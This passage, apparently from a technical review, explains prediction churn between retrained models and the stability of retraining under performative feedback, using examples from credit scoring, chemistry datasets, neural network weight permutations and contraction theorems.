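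Researchers can separate these sources by changing one at a time. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) does this theoretically for a simplified kind of network, comparing models that share their training data, their random weights, or neither. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) does it experimentally with image classifiers. When two networks differed only in their starting weights or in the order of the data, the share of test images on which they disagreed was typically between 77% and 100% of their error rate. When the networks were trained on entirely different images, that share was about 100% to 111% of their error rate. For a network with a 10% error rate, churn would be roughly 8% to 10% from the random seed alone, and only slightly more from replacing all the data.

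Jiang and colleagues prove that if training runs are well calibrated as a group, two runs disagree, on average, as often as a single run is wrong. Suppose that for some type of applicant, 80% of training runs predict repayment and 80% of such applicants do repay. A randomly chosen run is then wrong with probability $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$. Two runs disagree with the same probability, because the second run's prediction has the same 80/20 split as the outcomes.

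The rule is less exact on small scientific datasets. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained a small neural network ten times on each of nine chemistry datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier. Each run used a bootstrap sample, which is the same size as the original training set but drawn from it with replacement, so it leaves out about 37% of the original cases. Across all 45 pairs of models, accuracy differed within a pair by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset, while 8.0% to 21.8% of test cases changed class. This churn was 52% to 77% of the models' error rates, so Jiang and colleagues' rule would have overestimated it on these data.

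The averages understate the instability in the cases users are likely to care about most. On the blood–brain barrier data, 18.0% of predictions changed for the rarer class of molecule, compared with 5.2% for the common one. Prastalo and Jablonka also looked at the ten molecules that each model ranked highest, since a laboratory might test only those. On their largest dataset, two models' top tens shared less than one molecule on average. More training data did not reliably reduce churn. On BACE, a dataset of drug candidates, churn was 18.2% with 200 training molecules, 14.9% with 800 and 16.1% with 968.

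Bootstrap samples are a severe test, because an ordinary update keeps most of the old data. Watson-Daniels and colleagues simulated updates on data about income (Adult), credit and mortgage applications (HMDA), by training one model on part of the data and its successor on all of it. They also measured how many test cases received conflicting predictions from a set of near-equal models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The results for their standard neural network were:

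| Data | Conflict among near-equal models | Churn, 50% to 100% of data | Churn, 95% to 100% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4.7% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| Credit | 5.3% | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| HMDA | 2.1% | 4.2% | 0.7% |

On the credit data, adding 5% more cases changed 2.9% of predictions, more than half the share changed by doubling the dataset. A second type of network, designed to estimate its own uncertainty, was less stable. Nearly equivalent versions of it gave conflicting predictions on 10% to 14% of cases.

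### Predicting which cases will flip

Disagreement among the same near-equal models gives some warning of whose predictions may change. Watson-Daniels and colleagues flagged every case on which these models conflicted, then checked how many of the later flips were among them. The standard network's flags caught 73% to 85% of flips in the small update and 47% to 68% in the large one. But many flagged cases did not flip. On the credit data, the flags covered 5.3% of cases, and the reported averages imply that a little under half of those flipped in the small update.

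Training just one extra model takes less compute. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked cases by how unstable their predictions were across two training runs, and assumed a person would review the most unstable 30%. This caught 48% to 83% of flips, depending on the dataset, compared with 30% for a random selection of the same size. The paper's introduction gives a range of 58% to 100% for one extra run, but its detailed results show that those figures require all ten runs. Those figures are also closer to an upper limit than a test of how well the ranking predicts flips, because the ranking then uses the same flips it is supposed to predict.

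Ranking cases by a single model's uncertainty requires no extra run and works nearly as well on some datasets. When the reviewer sees only the top 10%, it catches 21% to 47% of flips, compared with 25% to 60% when ranking by one extra run. For a bank with few reviewers, the extra run is probably worthwhile, but on some datasets it will still miss most of the unstable decisions.

### People who have learned when to trust a model

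Some flips are improvements, and customers or staff may welcome them. Flips from correct to incorrect do more damage, because people learn where a model is reliable. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a 95% accurate system about elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a 98% accurate system that makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting it for those patients.

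In one experiment, paid online workers labelled objects as defective or not over 150 rounds. In each round, a worker could accept the system's recommendation, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer without gaining or losing money. The system began at 80% accuracy and made its mistakes on a recognisable type of object, such as blue squares. Halfway through, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Workers did better when the update only removed errors, but when it introduced errors on objects for which they had learned to trust the system, they did worse than they would have with no update.

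The payments help explain the size of the harm. A worker who knew exactly when to trust the system would earn an average of 3.2 cents per round before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the better system could add at most 15 cents to a worker's earnings, less than the worker would lose by accepting one wrong recommendation. The same update might have helped if the penalties had been milder.

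Bansal and colleagues use a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. They trained credit models on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The updated logistic regression was better at ranking borrowers by risk, but its compatibility score was only 0.66, so it was wrong on about a third of the cases the old model had got right. The score was 0.40 for predicting deaths in hospital.

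These reactions can also let noise in a model's predictions affect its future training data. Jessica Hullman, in *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, points out that when a person overrules a model more often after an update, the decisions, and so the data, change by more than the change in the model would suggest. Theorems about retraining usually assume instead that small changes in a model have small effects. If loan officers stopped using a credit model after a few surprising recommendations, its next training data would largely reflect their own judgement.

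### What it costs to reduce churn

The oldest remedy is to train the new model to predict more like the old one. Where the old model was right, Cormier and colleagues replace the true label with a mixture of that label and the old model's output. Where it was wrong, they keep the true label but give it less weight. This reduced churn by 14% to 46% across all nine experiments and changed the new model's accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. But in one experiment, accuracy fell sharply once the old model's share of the mixture passed 80%.

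Bansal and colleagues instead add a penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right, which does not reward the new model for copying old mistakes. They found that the new model could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of performance, but that high compatibility reduced performance.

In *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) keep both the old and new models in use, without changing how the new one is trained. In one version, the system uses the new model's prediction only if that model is more confident than the old one, both at the end of training and on average during it. Otherwise it uses the old model's prediction. On the Adult data, this cut losses from 2.8% of cases to 0.7%, compared with 1.3% for a method that trains the new model to imitate the old one. Accuracy was at least as high as with ordinary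 retraining, but every prediction requires running two models.

Adam and colleagues tested only one update. After it, users receive predictions from a combination of both models, so the system would have to keep that combination and add a third model to protect them from losses at the next update. The method also relies on the old model's confidence, and Adam and colleagues assume that the old and new data come from the same distribution. If applicants have since learned how to pass the old model, it may make wrong predictions about them with high confidence.

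Prastalo and Jablonka's more recent remedies stabilise the training procedure itself. Bagging trains several networks on different bootstrap samples and averages their predictions. With five networks, it cut churn by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy, but required five times the training computation. Their own method, twin-bootstrap, trains two networks together and penalises differences between their predictions. It cut churn by a median of 65% and used about twice the computation of ordinary training. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average, but by 7.1 points on one dataset. On a different type of network, the same penalty lowered accuracy by 16 points until they weakened the penalty.

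Averaging networks trained on the *same* sample did not consistently reduce churn in these experiments, although Adam and colleagues had found such averages very effective. This is probably because the noise came from different sources. The chemistry datasets are small, so predictions depend heavily on the choice of sample, and averaging over random seeds does not reduce that variation. It therefore helps to identify the source of churn before choosing a remedy.

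### Separating noise from feedback

Researchers who compare language models have begun to measure noise before interpreting a change. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to successive versions of small open models, ten times each, and counted a question as changed only if the shift exceeded the variation between repeated answers. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with the newer model reliably better on 15.3% of questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. For a pair of Llama models, using a single answer per question would have missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it did show would have been within the noise.

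Measuring the noise in training requires retraining the model, because repeated answers from one trained model show only that model's noise. The control condition in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) is retraining with a new random seed, using the same data and recipe and no intervention. The paper's benchmark scores varied between training runs about twice as much as expected from the usual error bar.

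Training two models on data from the same deployment gives a similar control for systems that change their own data. The bankruptcy researchers could have done this. The version below is only a proposal.

1. Deploy one version of the model. From the data collected under it, draw two separate samples of equal size and train a model on each, $A_1$ and $A_2$.
2. Deploy the next version and do the same, with the same sample size and training recipe, to get $B_1$ and $B_2$.
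3. Run all four models on one fixed set of cases. The baseline churn is the average of the churn between $A_1$ and $A_2$ and the churn between $B_1$ and $B_2$.
4. Average the churn over the four pairs that combine an $A$ model with a $B$ model, and subtract the baseline.

For a yes-or-no decision, what remains has an exact meaning. Let $p$ be the probability that a model trained on data from the first deployment approves a given applicant, and $q$ the same probability for the second deployment. On average over training runs, the baseline is $p(1-p) + q(1-q)$ and the churn across deployments is $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. The difference is

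$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - p(1-p) - q(1-q) = (p-q)^2$$

The excess churn is the average of this quantity over all applicants. It is zero if the data from both deployments lead to the same chances of approval, however noisy the training is.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the bank runs four such models on 10,000 old applications. $A_1$ and $A_2$ disagree on 800 of them and $B_1$ and $B_2$ on 1,000, so the baseline is 9%. Pairs from different deployments disagree on an average of 1,200, or 12%. Three quarters of the churn the bank would normally see is therefore noise, and the excess is 3 percentage points. That excess is not a count of the people affected. It could mean that 3% of applicants went from certain approval to certain rejection or the reverse, or that 12% of applicants had their chance of approval change by 50 points, since $0.12 \times 0.5^2 = 0.03$. With only four models, the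 excess would also be a rough estimate, so the bank should repeat the training several times to see how much it varies.

Excess churn shows that the data changed, but not whether the predictions caused the change. A recession between the two deployments would have the same effect. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) notes that standard methods for detecting changes in data share this weakness, and proposes an experiment. For a set period, the system assigns predictions by a fixed pattern instead of using the model, giving one label to cases in one range of a feature and the other label to cases in the next range. It then swaps the labels. If similar cases become more common when they receive a particular label, the predictions are probably the cause.

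In simulations, this method detected strong feedback well, and longer periods between swaps made detection easier. With no feedback, it still raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, even though Gower-Winter and colleagues had set their statistical test's threshold at 1%. A bank also couldn't decide loans by an arbitrary pattern. It could more reasonably deploy the old and new versions at the same time in randomly chosen branches and train the $A$ and $B$ models on data from the two groups. A recession would affect both groups, so a difference larger than chance would explain would have to come from the deployed versions, as long as applicants in one group did not react to what happened in the other.

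Even then, zero excess would not rule out feedback. If the two versions are nearly identical, people respond to both in the same way, so the two deployments produce the same data no matter how strong the response is.

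## Neural networks: comparing weights or comparing predictions

On the ring-shaped data, Zhong and colleagues' neural network classified 97.4% of cases correctly, yet the cosine between the weights of successive versions averaged only 0.099. This corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, as if each round had produced an unrelated model. But a network's weights can change completely while its predictions stay the same.

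### One network, two lists of weights

A neural network has hidden units between its inputs and its output. Each unit adds up the inputs using its own incoming weights, passes the sum through a fixed curve $\sigma$, and contributes the result to the output through an outgoing weight. Consider a credit network with two inputs, income $x_1$ and debt $x_2$, and two hidden units:

$$f(x) = \sigma(x_1) - \sigma(x_2)$$

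The income unit has incoming weights $(1, 0)$ and outgoing weight $1$. The debt unit has incoming weights $(0, 1)$ and outgoing weight $-1$. Swapping the two units changes no prediction, because the output is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter. But the list of hidden-layer weights changes from $(1,0,0,1)$ to $(0,1,1,0)$, and the cosine between those lists is

$$\frac{1\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 1 + 0\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0$$

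Without the swap, the cosine would be 1. The experiment's cosine also includes the outgoing weights. With those added, the two weight lists are $(1,0,0,1,1,-1)$ and $(0,1,1,0,-1,1)$, and their cosine is $-0.5$, so two identical predictors look partly opposed.

The units in each of the experimental network's two eight-unit layers can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so the same network has about 1.6 billion possible arrangements. If each round of training starts from new random weights, the resulting arrangement is random. The paper doesn't specify whether each round started this way, but the scores suggest that it did. With two inputs, a network of this shape has 88 connection weights, and two random directions in 88 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero. If training had continued from the previous round's weights, the units would probably have kept their places, and the scores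 would have been higher in at least some of the seventeen settings.

Accuracy gives a better idea of how much the network's behaviour changed. If two such versions were tested on the same data, the churn bound would limit their disagreement to 5.2% of cases, or 26 of the 500 points. That limit is only suggestive, because the points move between rounds and each version's accuracy is measured on its own moved points.

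An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose companies go bankrupt if their original debt ratio was above 4, and two models each flag companies with positive scores. The first model scores a company with debt ratio $x$ as $x - 3$, and every company responds by cutting its ratio by 1. The second uses the score $2x - 4$, and every company responds by cutting its ratio by 2. Both models are right about every company after it responds. But on a fixed list of companies with ratios between 2 and 3, they disagree about every company, because only the second model flags them.

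The 5.2% limit applies to the results that individual cases receive, as long as every round starts from the same 500 points. This feedback changes a point's features but not its class, so each version correctly classifies 97.4% of the same points after they have moved. On the rings, nearly every point therefore kept getting the same result, and the low cosine is misleading. On the bankruptcy data, the network's accuracy was at most 74.0% and some companies' correct labels changed between rounds, so its low cosine there is compatible with either steady or very unsteady decisions.

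### Measuring the distance between predictions

Mehrnaz Mofakhami, Ioannis Mitliagkas and Gauthier Gidel had already moved the theory from weights to predictions in 2023, in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*. They assume that people respond to what a model predicts, so the distribution map becomes $D(f_\theta)$ instead of $D(\theta)$. Swapping hidden units then has no effect on the data. They measure the distance between two models as

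$$\|f - f'\|^2 = \int \|f(x) - f'(x)\|^2\, p(x)\, dx$$

where $p$ is the base population, meaning the people as they were before anyone deployed a model. In other words, it is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. For the network and its swapped copy, it is zero.

If the predictions are all 0 or 1, this quantity is exactly churn. For probabilities, the two can differ. Changing every applicant's score from 0.49 to 0.51 gives a squared distance of only 0.0004, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it reverses every decision. Squared distance does limit churn if scores are not close to the cutoff. If every applicant's old score was at least 0.1 from the cutoff, flipping a decision requires a change of at least 0.1, so a squared distance of 0.001 allows at most $0.001/0.1^2 = 10\%$ of decisions to flip.

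Mofakhami and colleagues make four assumptions:

- Models with similar predictions produce similar data. The difference between the two resulting distributions, measured by the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence, is at most $\varepsilon\|f - f'\|^2$.
- No deployment changes the population too drastically. The squared distance between two models on the base population is at most $C$ times their squared distance on the population that any deployed model produces.
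- The loss curves upwards as a function of the prediction, at a rate of at least $\gamma$.
- The slope of the loss, again as a function of the prediction, is never steeper than $M$.

If $G(\theta)$ is the model that retraining produces after $\theta$, they prove that

$$\|f_{G(\theta)} - f_{G(\theta')}\| \le \frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M}{\gamma}\,\|f_\theta - f_{\theta'}\|$$

When $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M/\gamma < 1$, each round brings the predictions closer to those of a single stable model. The argument is the same as for the bankruptcy classifier, with predictions in place of weights. The average slope of the loss changes by at most $M\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times the distance between the deployed models, so the best predictions move by at most $M\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\gamma$ times that distance. The factor $\sqrt{C}$ converts this bound from a deployed model's population to the base population.

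The two-unit network also shows why earlier theorems, which require a loss that is convex in the weights, exclude neural networks. A convex function's value midway between two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. The network and its swapped copy have the same loss, so if the loss were convex in the weights, averaging their weights could not increase it. But the averaged network has outgoing weights $(0, 0)$ and predicts 0 for everyone. Averaging the two networks' predictions instead gives back the original predictions. The squared error $\frac{1}{2}(f(x) - y)^2$ is convex in the prediction $f(x)$ for any network, so a proof about predictions can still use convexity.

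Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can diverge if any one of their assumptions fails, including convexity in the weights. Mofakhami and colleagues avoid this result by assuming more about the feedback, whose effect on the data they measure with the $\chi^2$ divergence. This divergence is infinite if one model produces data where another produces none. If debt ratios range from 2 to 6 and every company cuts its ratio by 1, some companies end up below 2, where there was no data before, and the assumption fails. Perdomo and colleagues use a weaker distance, which depends on how far the data move. Mofakhami and colleagues construct a case in which, under that weaker distance, retraining alternates between two models forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Zhong and colleagues' feature feedback moves cases directly, so Mofakhami and colleagues' theorem doesn't automatically cover the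 network in Zhong and colleagues' experiment.

The main result also requires that the average of any two available prediction functions is available, which rules out networks of a fixed size. For example, averaging the predictions of two six-unit networks generally gives a function that no six-unit network can produce. The paper's second result covers such networks for squared-error loss, provided they can approximate the best predictions closely. Under this result, the condition becomes $2\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M/\gamma < 1$, and retraining reaches only a neighbourhood of the stable predictions, which shrinks as the approximation improves. Both results also assume that each round finds the best-fitting network, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

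### Applicants who try again

To test the theory, Mofakhami and colleagues simulate feedback with a procedure they call Resample-if-Rejected. It works as follows for a loan applicant:

1. The simulation draws an applicant with features $x$ from the base population, and the model predicts a risk $f(x)$ between 0 and $1-\delta$.
2. It rejects the applicant with probability $f(x) + \delta$.
3. If it rejects the applicant, it replaces the features that are easy to change, such as the number of open credit lines, with those of a randomly chosen person. Monthly income and other features that are hard to change stay the same.

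The simulation doesn't screen applicants again after step 3. If it replaced all the features, the density of applicants with features $x$ would be

$$p_f(x) = p(x)\big[1 - (f(x) + \delta) + \bar g\big]$$

where $\bar g$ is the average probability of rejection. High-risk profiles become rarer, but none disappears, which keeps the $\chi^2$ divergence finite. For this feedback and squared-error loss, the constants are $\varepsilon = C = 1/\delta$, $M = 1 - \delta$ and $\gamma = 1$. The factor in the main theorem is therefore $(1-\delta)/\delta$, and the one for neural networks is twice that. For the four values that Mofakhami and colleagues tested, this gives:

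| $\delta$ | Probability of rejection | Factor, main theorem | Factor, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | 9 | 18 |

The theorem covers neural networks, which are flexible models, but in this example its guarantee requires $\delta$ to be above two thirds. The simulation then rejects at least two thirds of applicants whatever the model predicts, so the model affects only the remaining third of the probability.

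The experiment used *Give Me Some Credit*, a public Kaggle dataset with 11 features per applicant and a label for whether the applicant defaulted. The network had one hidden layer of six units. In each round, the researchers trained it until the loss changed by less than $10^{-9}$ between steps, then deployed it and let the applicants respond. For $\delta = 0.9$, they recorded the loss and accuracy twice per round, once after retraining on the previous model's data and again after the applicants responded. For the other values of $\delta$, they plotted only the loss.

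Retraining settled at 0.7 and 0.9, as the theory predicts, and also settled with hidden layers of 8, 16 and 32 units. The theory makes no prediction for 0.1 or 0.4. The paper presents the results only as curves.

These curves don't test the theorem directly, because it concerns the distance between successive prediction functions, which the researchers didn't plot. Loss and accuracy can level off while individual predictions keep changing, as they do between ordinary training runs. The researchers could have checked for this by comparing the predictions of each pair of consecutive networks on the same set of applications.

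The simulation also departs from the proof, which assumes that the probability of default for a given set of features never changes. In the simulation, a rejected applicant keeps the same outcome but receives another person's credit lines, which weakens any link between credit lines and default. Mofakhami and colleagues expect the network to learn to rely more on other features, such as income. This effect is plausible and useful, but it comes from a change that the proof rules out.

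### Later results for nonconvex models

In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) measure the distance between predictions on the deployed model's own population instead of the base population. This removes $C$ from the condition, which becomes $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,M/\gamma < 1$ with $\varepsilon$ redefined to match. They prove that, under these assumptions, retraining on only the latest data cannot achieve a better general rate. Their theorem still requires that any average of available prediction functions is also available, so it doesn't fully cover networks of a fixed size.

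They also claim a better guarantee for Resample-if-Rejected, but they confuse a distance with its square in the proof, and a small example contradicts the result. Let $\delta = 0.5$. Suppose one model gives the highest possible score, 0.5, to 1% of applicants and 0 to the rest, while another gives everyone 0. For these two models $\varepsilon$ has to be at least 3.86, but the claimed value is 2.71. As the high-scoring group gets smaller, the required value approaches 4, which equals $1/\delta^2$ and gives the same condition as the earlier theorem.

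Their credit experiment used $\delta = 0.55$, for which the network factor is 1.64 and the 2023 paper does not guarantee that retraining will settle. All the methods still settled at nearly the same loss over 50 rounds, averaged across 500 runs. The theoretical condition is therefore sufficient for retraining to settle, but not necessary. Training on the last two rounds' data instead of only the latest nearly halved the change in a model's loss when applicants responded to it, especially in the early rounds.

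Other researchers still compare weights but accept a weaker kind of stability. In *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, Li and Wai (2024) study a model that takes a small training step on newly sampled data and then redeploys. They prove that, on average, it approaches a point where the loss on the model's own data is nearly flat as a function of the weights. Noisier training steps and data that shifts more in response to the model leave it further from exact flatness, while deploying only once every several steps brings it closer. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this kind of approximate solution as what one can expect without convexity. The guarantee is modest because a flat point need not be the best fit, and full retraining could still produce a very different model.

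By contrast, the most general recent theorems, in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), assume nothing about how people respond but require a loss that is convex in the weights. Farina and Perdomo's method produces a set of models from which the institution picks at random. They show that averaging the parameters of that set gives a single stable model when feedback is weak and the loss meets stricter conditions. This step doesn't carry over to ordinary neural networks, because averaging the two-unit network with its swapped copy gives a model that predicts 0 for everyone.

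### When weights are more informative

Comparing predictions requires a set of cases, and in a performative setting the most relevant cases may not exist yet. Suppose that all past applicants had the same standardized score for savings as for income. One credit model uses only savings, with weights $(1, 0)$, and its successor uses only income, with weights $(0, 1)$. The two models give identical predictions for every past application, so churn and prediction distance are both zero. But under the savings model, applicants borrow from relatives to raise their balances before applying, and under the income model they take on extra shifts. The two models therefore produce different data, and their predictions for new applicants start to differ. The cosine between their weights is 0, so the bank could have detected the difference in advance by comparing weights.

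This example also violates Mofakhami and colleagues' first assumption, under which two models that agree across the base population must produce the same data. That assumption is reasonable when people react only to the score they receive, but less so when they learn what raises their score.

For linear models, weights also contain everything needed to compare predictions. If $f(x) = \theta\cdot x$, with the constant included as a feature equal to 1, then

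$$\|f - f'\|^2 = (\theta - \theta')^\top\, \Sigma\, (\theta - \theta')$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the chosen population. If the other features are standardized and uncorrelated, $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and the prediction distance equals the model gap. Otherwise, a bank that has stored the weights can calculate the prediction distance for any population whose $\Sigma$ it knows, including a hypothetical one. That works only if the features keep the same units from round to round.

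A bank with a linear credit model can therefore start by comparing weights, using the gap instead of the cosine if applicants respond more strongly to larger weights. If the bank retrains a neural network from random weights, it should compare predictions. It can run both versions on current applications and on copies with changes applicants are likely to make, such as a higher savings balance or fewer open credit lines. The copies would reveal the problem in the savings example, which doesn't show up in past applications. If training continues from the previous weights, the gap measures how far training moved the network, but small training steps keep the gap low even when decisions near the cutoff are flipping.

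Whether to compare scores or final decisions depends on which of them people experience. Mofakhami and colleagues acknowledge that people often respond to an action based on a prediction rather than to the prediction itself, and leave that case to future work. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the data can change abruptly in this case, because a tiny change in a score can move someone across the cutoff. A bank that tells applicants only whether they got the loan should compare approvals and rejections, even if the scores have barely changed.

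## Credit scoring: when retraining settles down

For a linear credit model, the distance between successive weights is a sensible first measure of consistency. Perdomo and colleagues used it in the simulation that accompanied their theorem on retraining. They trained a logistic regression on ten features of 18,357 people from *Give Me Some Credit*, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Applicants could change three of the features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real-estate loans they hold.

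Applicants respond to a deployed model by shifting those three features by $-\varepsilon\theta_S$, where $\theta_S$ contains the model's weights on them. This makes applicants look safer without changing their chance of repaying. Each retraining used all 18,357 people instead of a sample, which removes the sampling noise that made the bankruptcy results hard to interpret. Any remaining model gap therefore comes from the feedback.

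For small values of $\varepsilon$, the gap fell to numerical zero within a few rounds. For large values, the gap did not shrink, and retraining never settled.

### The contraction theorem

The theorem explains both results with three numbers.

- Sensitivity, $\varepsilon$, limits how far the data move when the deployed model changes. The distance between two datasets is the smallest average distance that cases must travel to turn one into the other. In the simulation, replacing $\theta$ with $\theta'$ moves every applicant by $\varepsilon\|\theta_S - \theta'_S\|$, so the $\varepsilon$ in the applicants' response is also a valid sensitivity.
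- Smoothness, $\beta$, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when a case's data change. The slope here is the rate at which the loss rises or falls as the weights change.
- Curvature, $\gamma$, is the slowest rate at which that slope increases as the weights move. A loss with high curvature is like a steep bowl. In a nearly flat bowl, a slight tilt moves the lowest point a long way.

With $G(\theta)$ again standing for the retrained model,

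$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

The proof is the same as for the bankruptcy classifier, with general constants. If two deployed models are a distance $r$ apart, the data they produce are at most $\varepsilon r$ apart. This changes the slope of the average loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon r$, which moves its minimum by at most $\beta\varepsilon r/\gamma$.

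By the theorem, the gap between consecutive versions of the model is at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times the previous gap. If this factor is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a forecaster predicts an average outcome, but publishing the forecast $\theta$ changes that average to $10 + \varepsilon\theta$. With squared-error loss, $\beta/\gamma = 1$, so each retraining multiplies the gap between successive forecasts by $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the forecasts are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, which approach a stable forecast of 20, and the gaps are 5, 2.5 and 1.25. If $\varepsilon = 1.5$, the forecasts are 10, 25, 47.5 and 81.25, and the gaps grow by half each time. Cosine consistency is 1 in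 both cases because every forecast is positive, so only the gap shows which loop is settling.

The factor also determines how reassuring a small gap is. If the factor is $\rho < 1$, the distance from the latest model to the stable one is at most $\rho/(1-\rho)$ times the latest gap. With $\rho = 0.5$, this limit equals the gap. In the example, the fourth forecast is 1.25 from both the third forecast and the stable one. With $\rho = 0.99$, the distance to the stable model could be 99 times the latest gap.

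### Why larger values also settled

The simulation used a curvature of $\gamma = 1000/18{,}357$, or 0.054, which came from a penalty on large weights. The full version of *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* gives $\beta$ as 4.72 for the same simulator, so the theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be below about 0.011. Perdomo and colleagues tested only one value that met this condition, 0.01, but retraining also settled at some larger values. Repeated gradient descent also settled for small $\varepsilon$, even though no tested value met that method's stricter condition.

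The theorem's bound on convergence speed is also loose. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the factor is about 0.87, which guarantees only that the gap will fall to 1% of its initial size within about 33 rounds. In the simulation, small values of $\varepsilon$ needed only a few rounds.

When retraining uses only the newest data, no better guarantee is possible from the same three numbers. Khorsandi and colleagues prove that in some problems the distance to the stable model shrinks no faster than the theorem guarantees, and the forecasting example above is one of them. Under the prediction-based assumptions discussed in the previous section, they also show that averaging the last two rounds of data lets retraining settle with a factor of up to about 1.15, a modest gain.

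The credit simulation is much easier than the worst case, partly because the published $\beta$ also has to limit how quickly the slope changes with the weights, and the proof never uses that limit. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) states the theorem without this requirement. Perdomo and colleagues put the part of $\beta$ that concerns the data at 2, which would lower the factor at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ from 0.87 to 0.37.

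The other reason is that the feedback shifts every applicant by the same amount, which, as shown earlier, a model can undo by raising its constant. The objective printed in the paper penalizes every weight and has no separate constant. If the bank added an unpenalized constant, its first model, fitted to unshifted data, would have some weights $w$. After everyone shifted by $-\varepsilon w_S$, retraining would return the same $w$ with a higher constant. Applicants would then shift by the same amount as before, so the second model would already be stable, however large $\varepsilon$ was. The theorem would not guarantee this stability, because the objective would have no minimum curvature in the unpenalized constant.

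In practice, some applicants don't respond to the model. Lee and Zrnic show that if only a share $s$ of the data responds, the factor falls to $s\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. With a quarter of the data responding, retraining can tolerate four times the sensitivity. They also let the rest of the data drift for outside reasons, such as a recession, which moves the stable model. If the stable model moves by $\Delta$ each round, their result implies that the deployed model eventually stays within about $\Delta/(1-\rho)$ of it. The model gap would then level off above zero, so a gap that stops shrinking doesn't prove that the feedback is too strong.

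### Risk and accuracy within a round

Perdomo and colleagues also measured the model's loss and accuracy in each round at $\varepsilon = 80$, where the theorem's factor is about 7,000. They took measurements before retraining, after retraining, and again once applicants had responded. Retraining improved the fit to the data that the previous model had produced. Applicants' responses to the new model then changed the loss and accuracy again before the next retraining. Accuracy broadly followed the loss, which matters because the theory concerns only the loss.

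The model gap limits the second of these changes. Let $L_z$ be the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a case's data move. Since deployment moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$ times the gap,

$$\big|\mathrm{Risk}(\theta_t, D(\theta_t)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta_t, D(\theta_{t-1}))\big| \le L_z\,\varepsilon\,\|\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}\|$$

The left side is the size of the launch effect, so if the gap is small enough, the pre-launch loss is a reliable estimate of the loss after launch, though it may still be high.

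Whether a gap is small enough depends on $\varepsilon$. For logistic regression, $L_z$ is at most the length of the weight vector. If that length is 1 and $\varepsilon = 80$, a gap of 0.01 allows the loss to change by up to 0.8, which is more than the loss from predicting a 50% risk for everyone (0.69). A gap of 0.0001 limits the change to 0.008.

### How far the stable model is from the best one

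Perdomo and colleagues also limit the distance between a stable model and the performative optimum:

$$\|\theta_{PO} - \theta_{PS}\| \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

Suppose the stable model and the optimum are a distance $r$ apart. The stable model is the best fit to its own data, so curvature makes the optimum's loss on that data higher by at least $\frac{\gamma}{2}r^2$. On the optimum's own data, its loss is no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable model's data. Switching from the stable model's data to the optimum's must therefore lower the optimum's loss by at least $\frac{\gamma}{2}r^2$. But the switch can change that loss by at most $L_z\varepsilon r$, so $r$ is at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$.

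In the credit simulation at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound means the distance between the stable model and the optimum is at most 37% of the optimum's length. At $\varepsilon = 0.03$ the limit rises to 110%, which no longer rules out a stable model whose weights are all zero, and at $\varepsilon = 80$ the bound is meaningless.

The bound also doesn't guarantee that a stable model exists or that retraining will reach one. It limits the distance between weights, and limiting the difference in loss requires a separate result. It doesn't imply that either model is accurate, since even the best available model may predict badly.

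### Paying for consistency with a penalty

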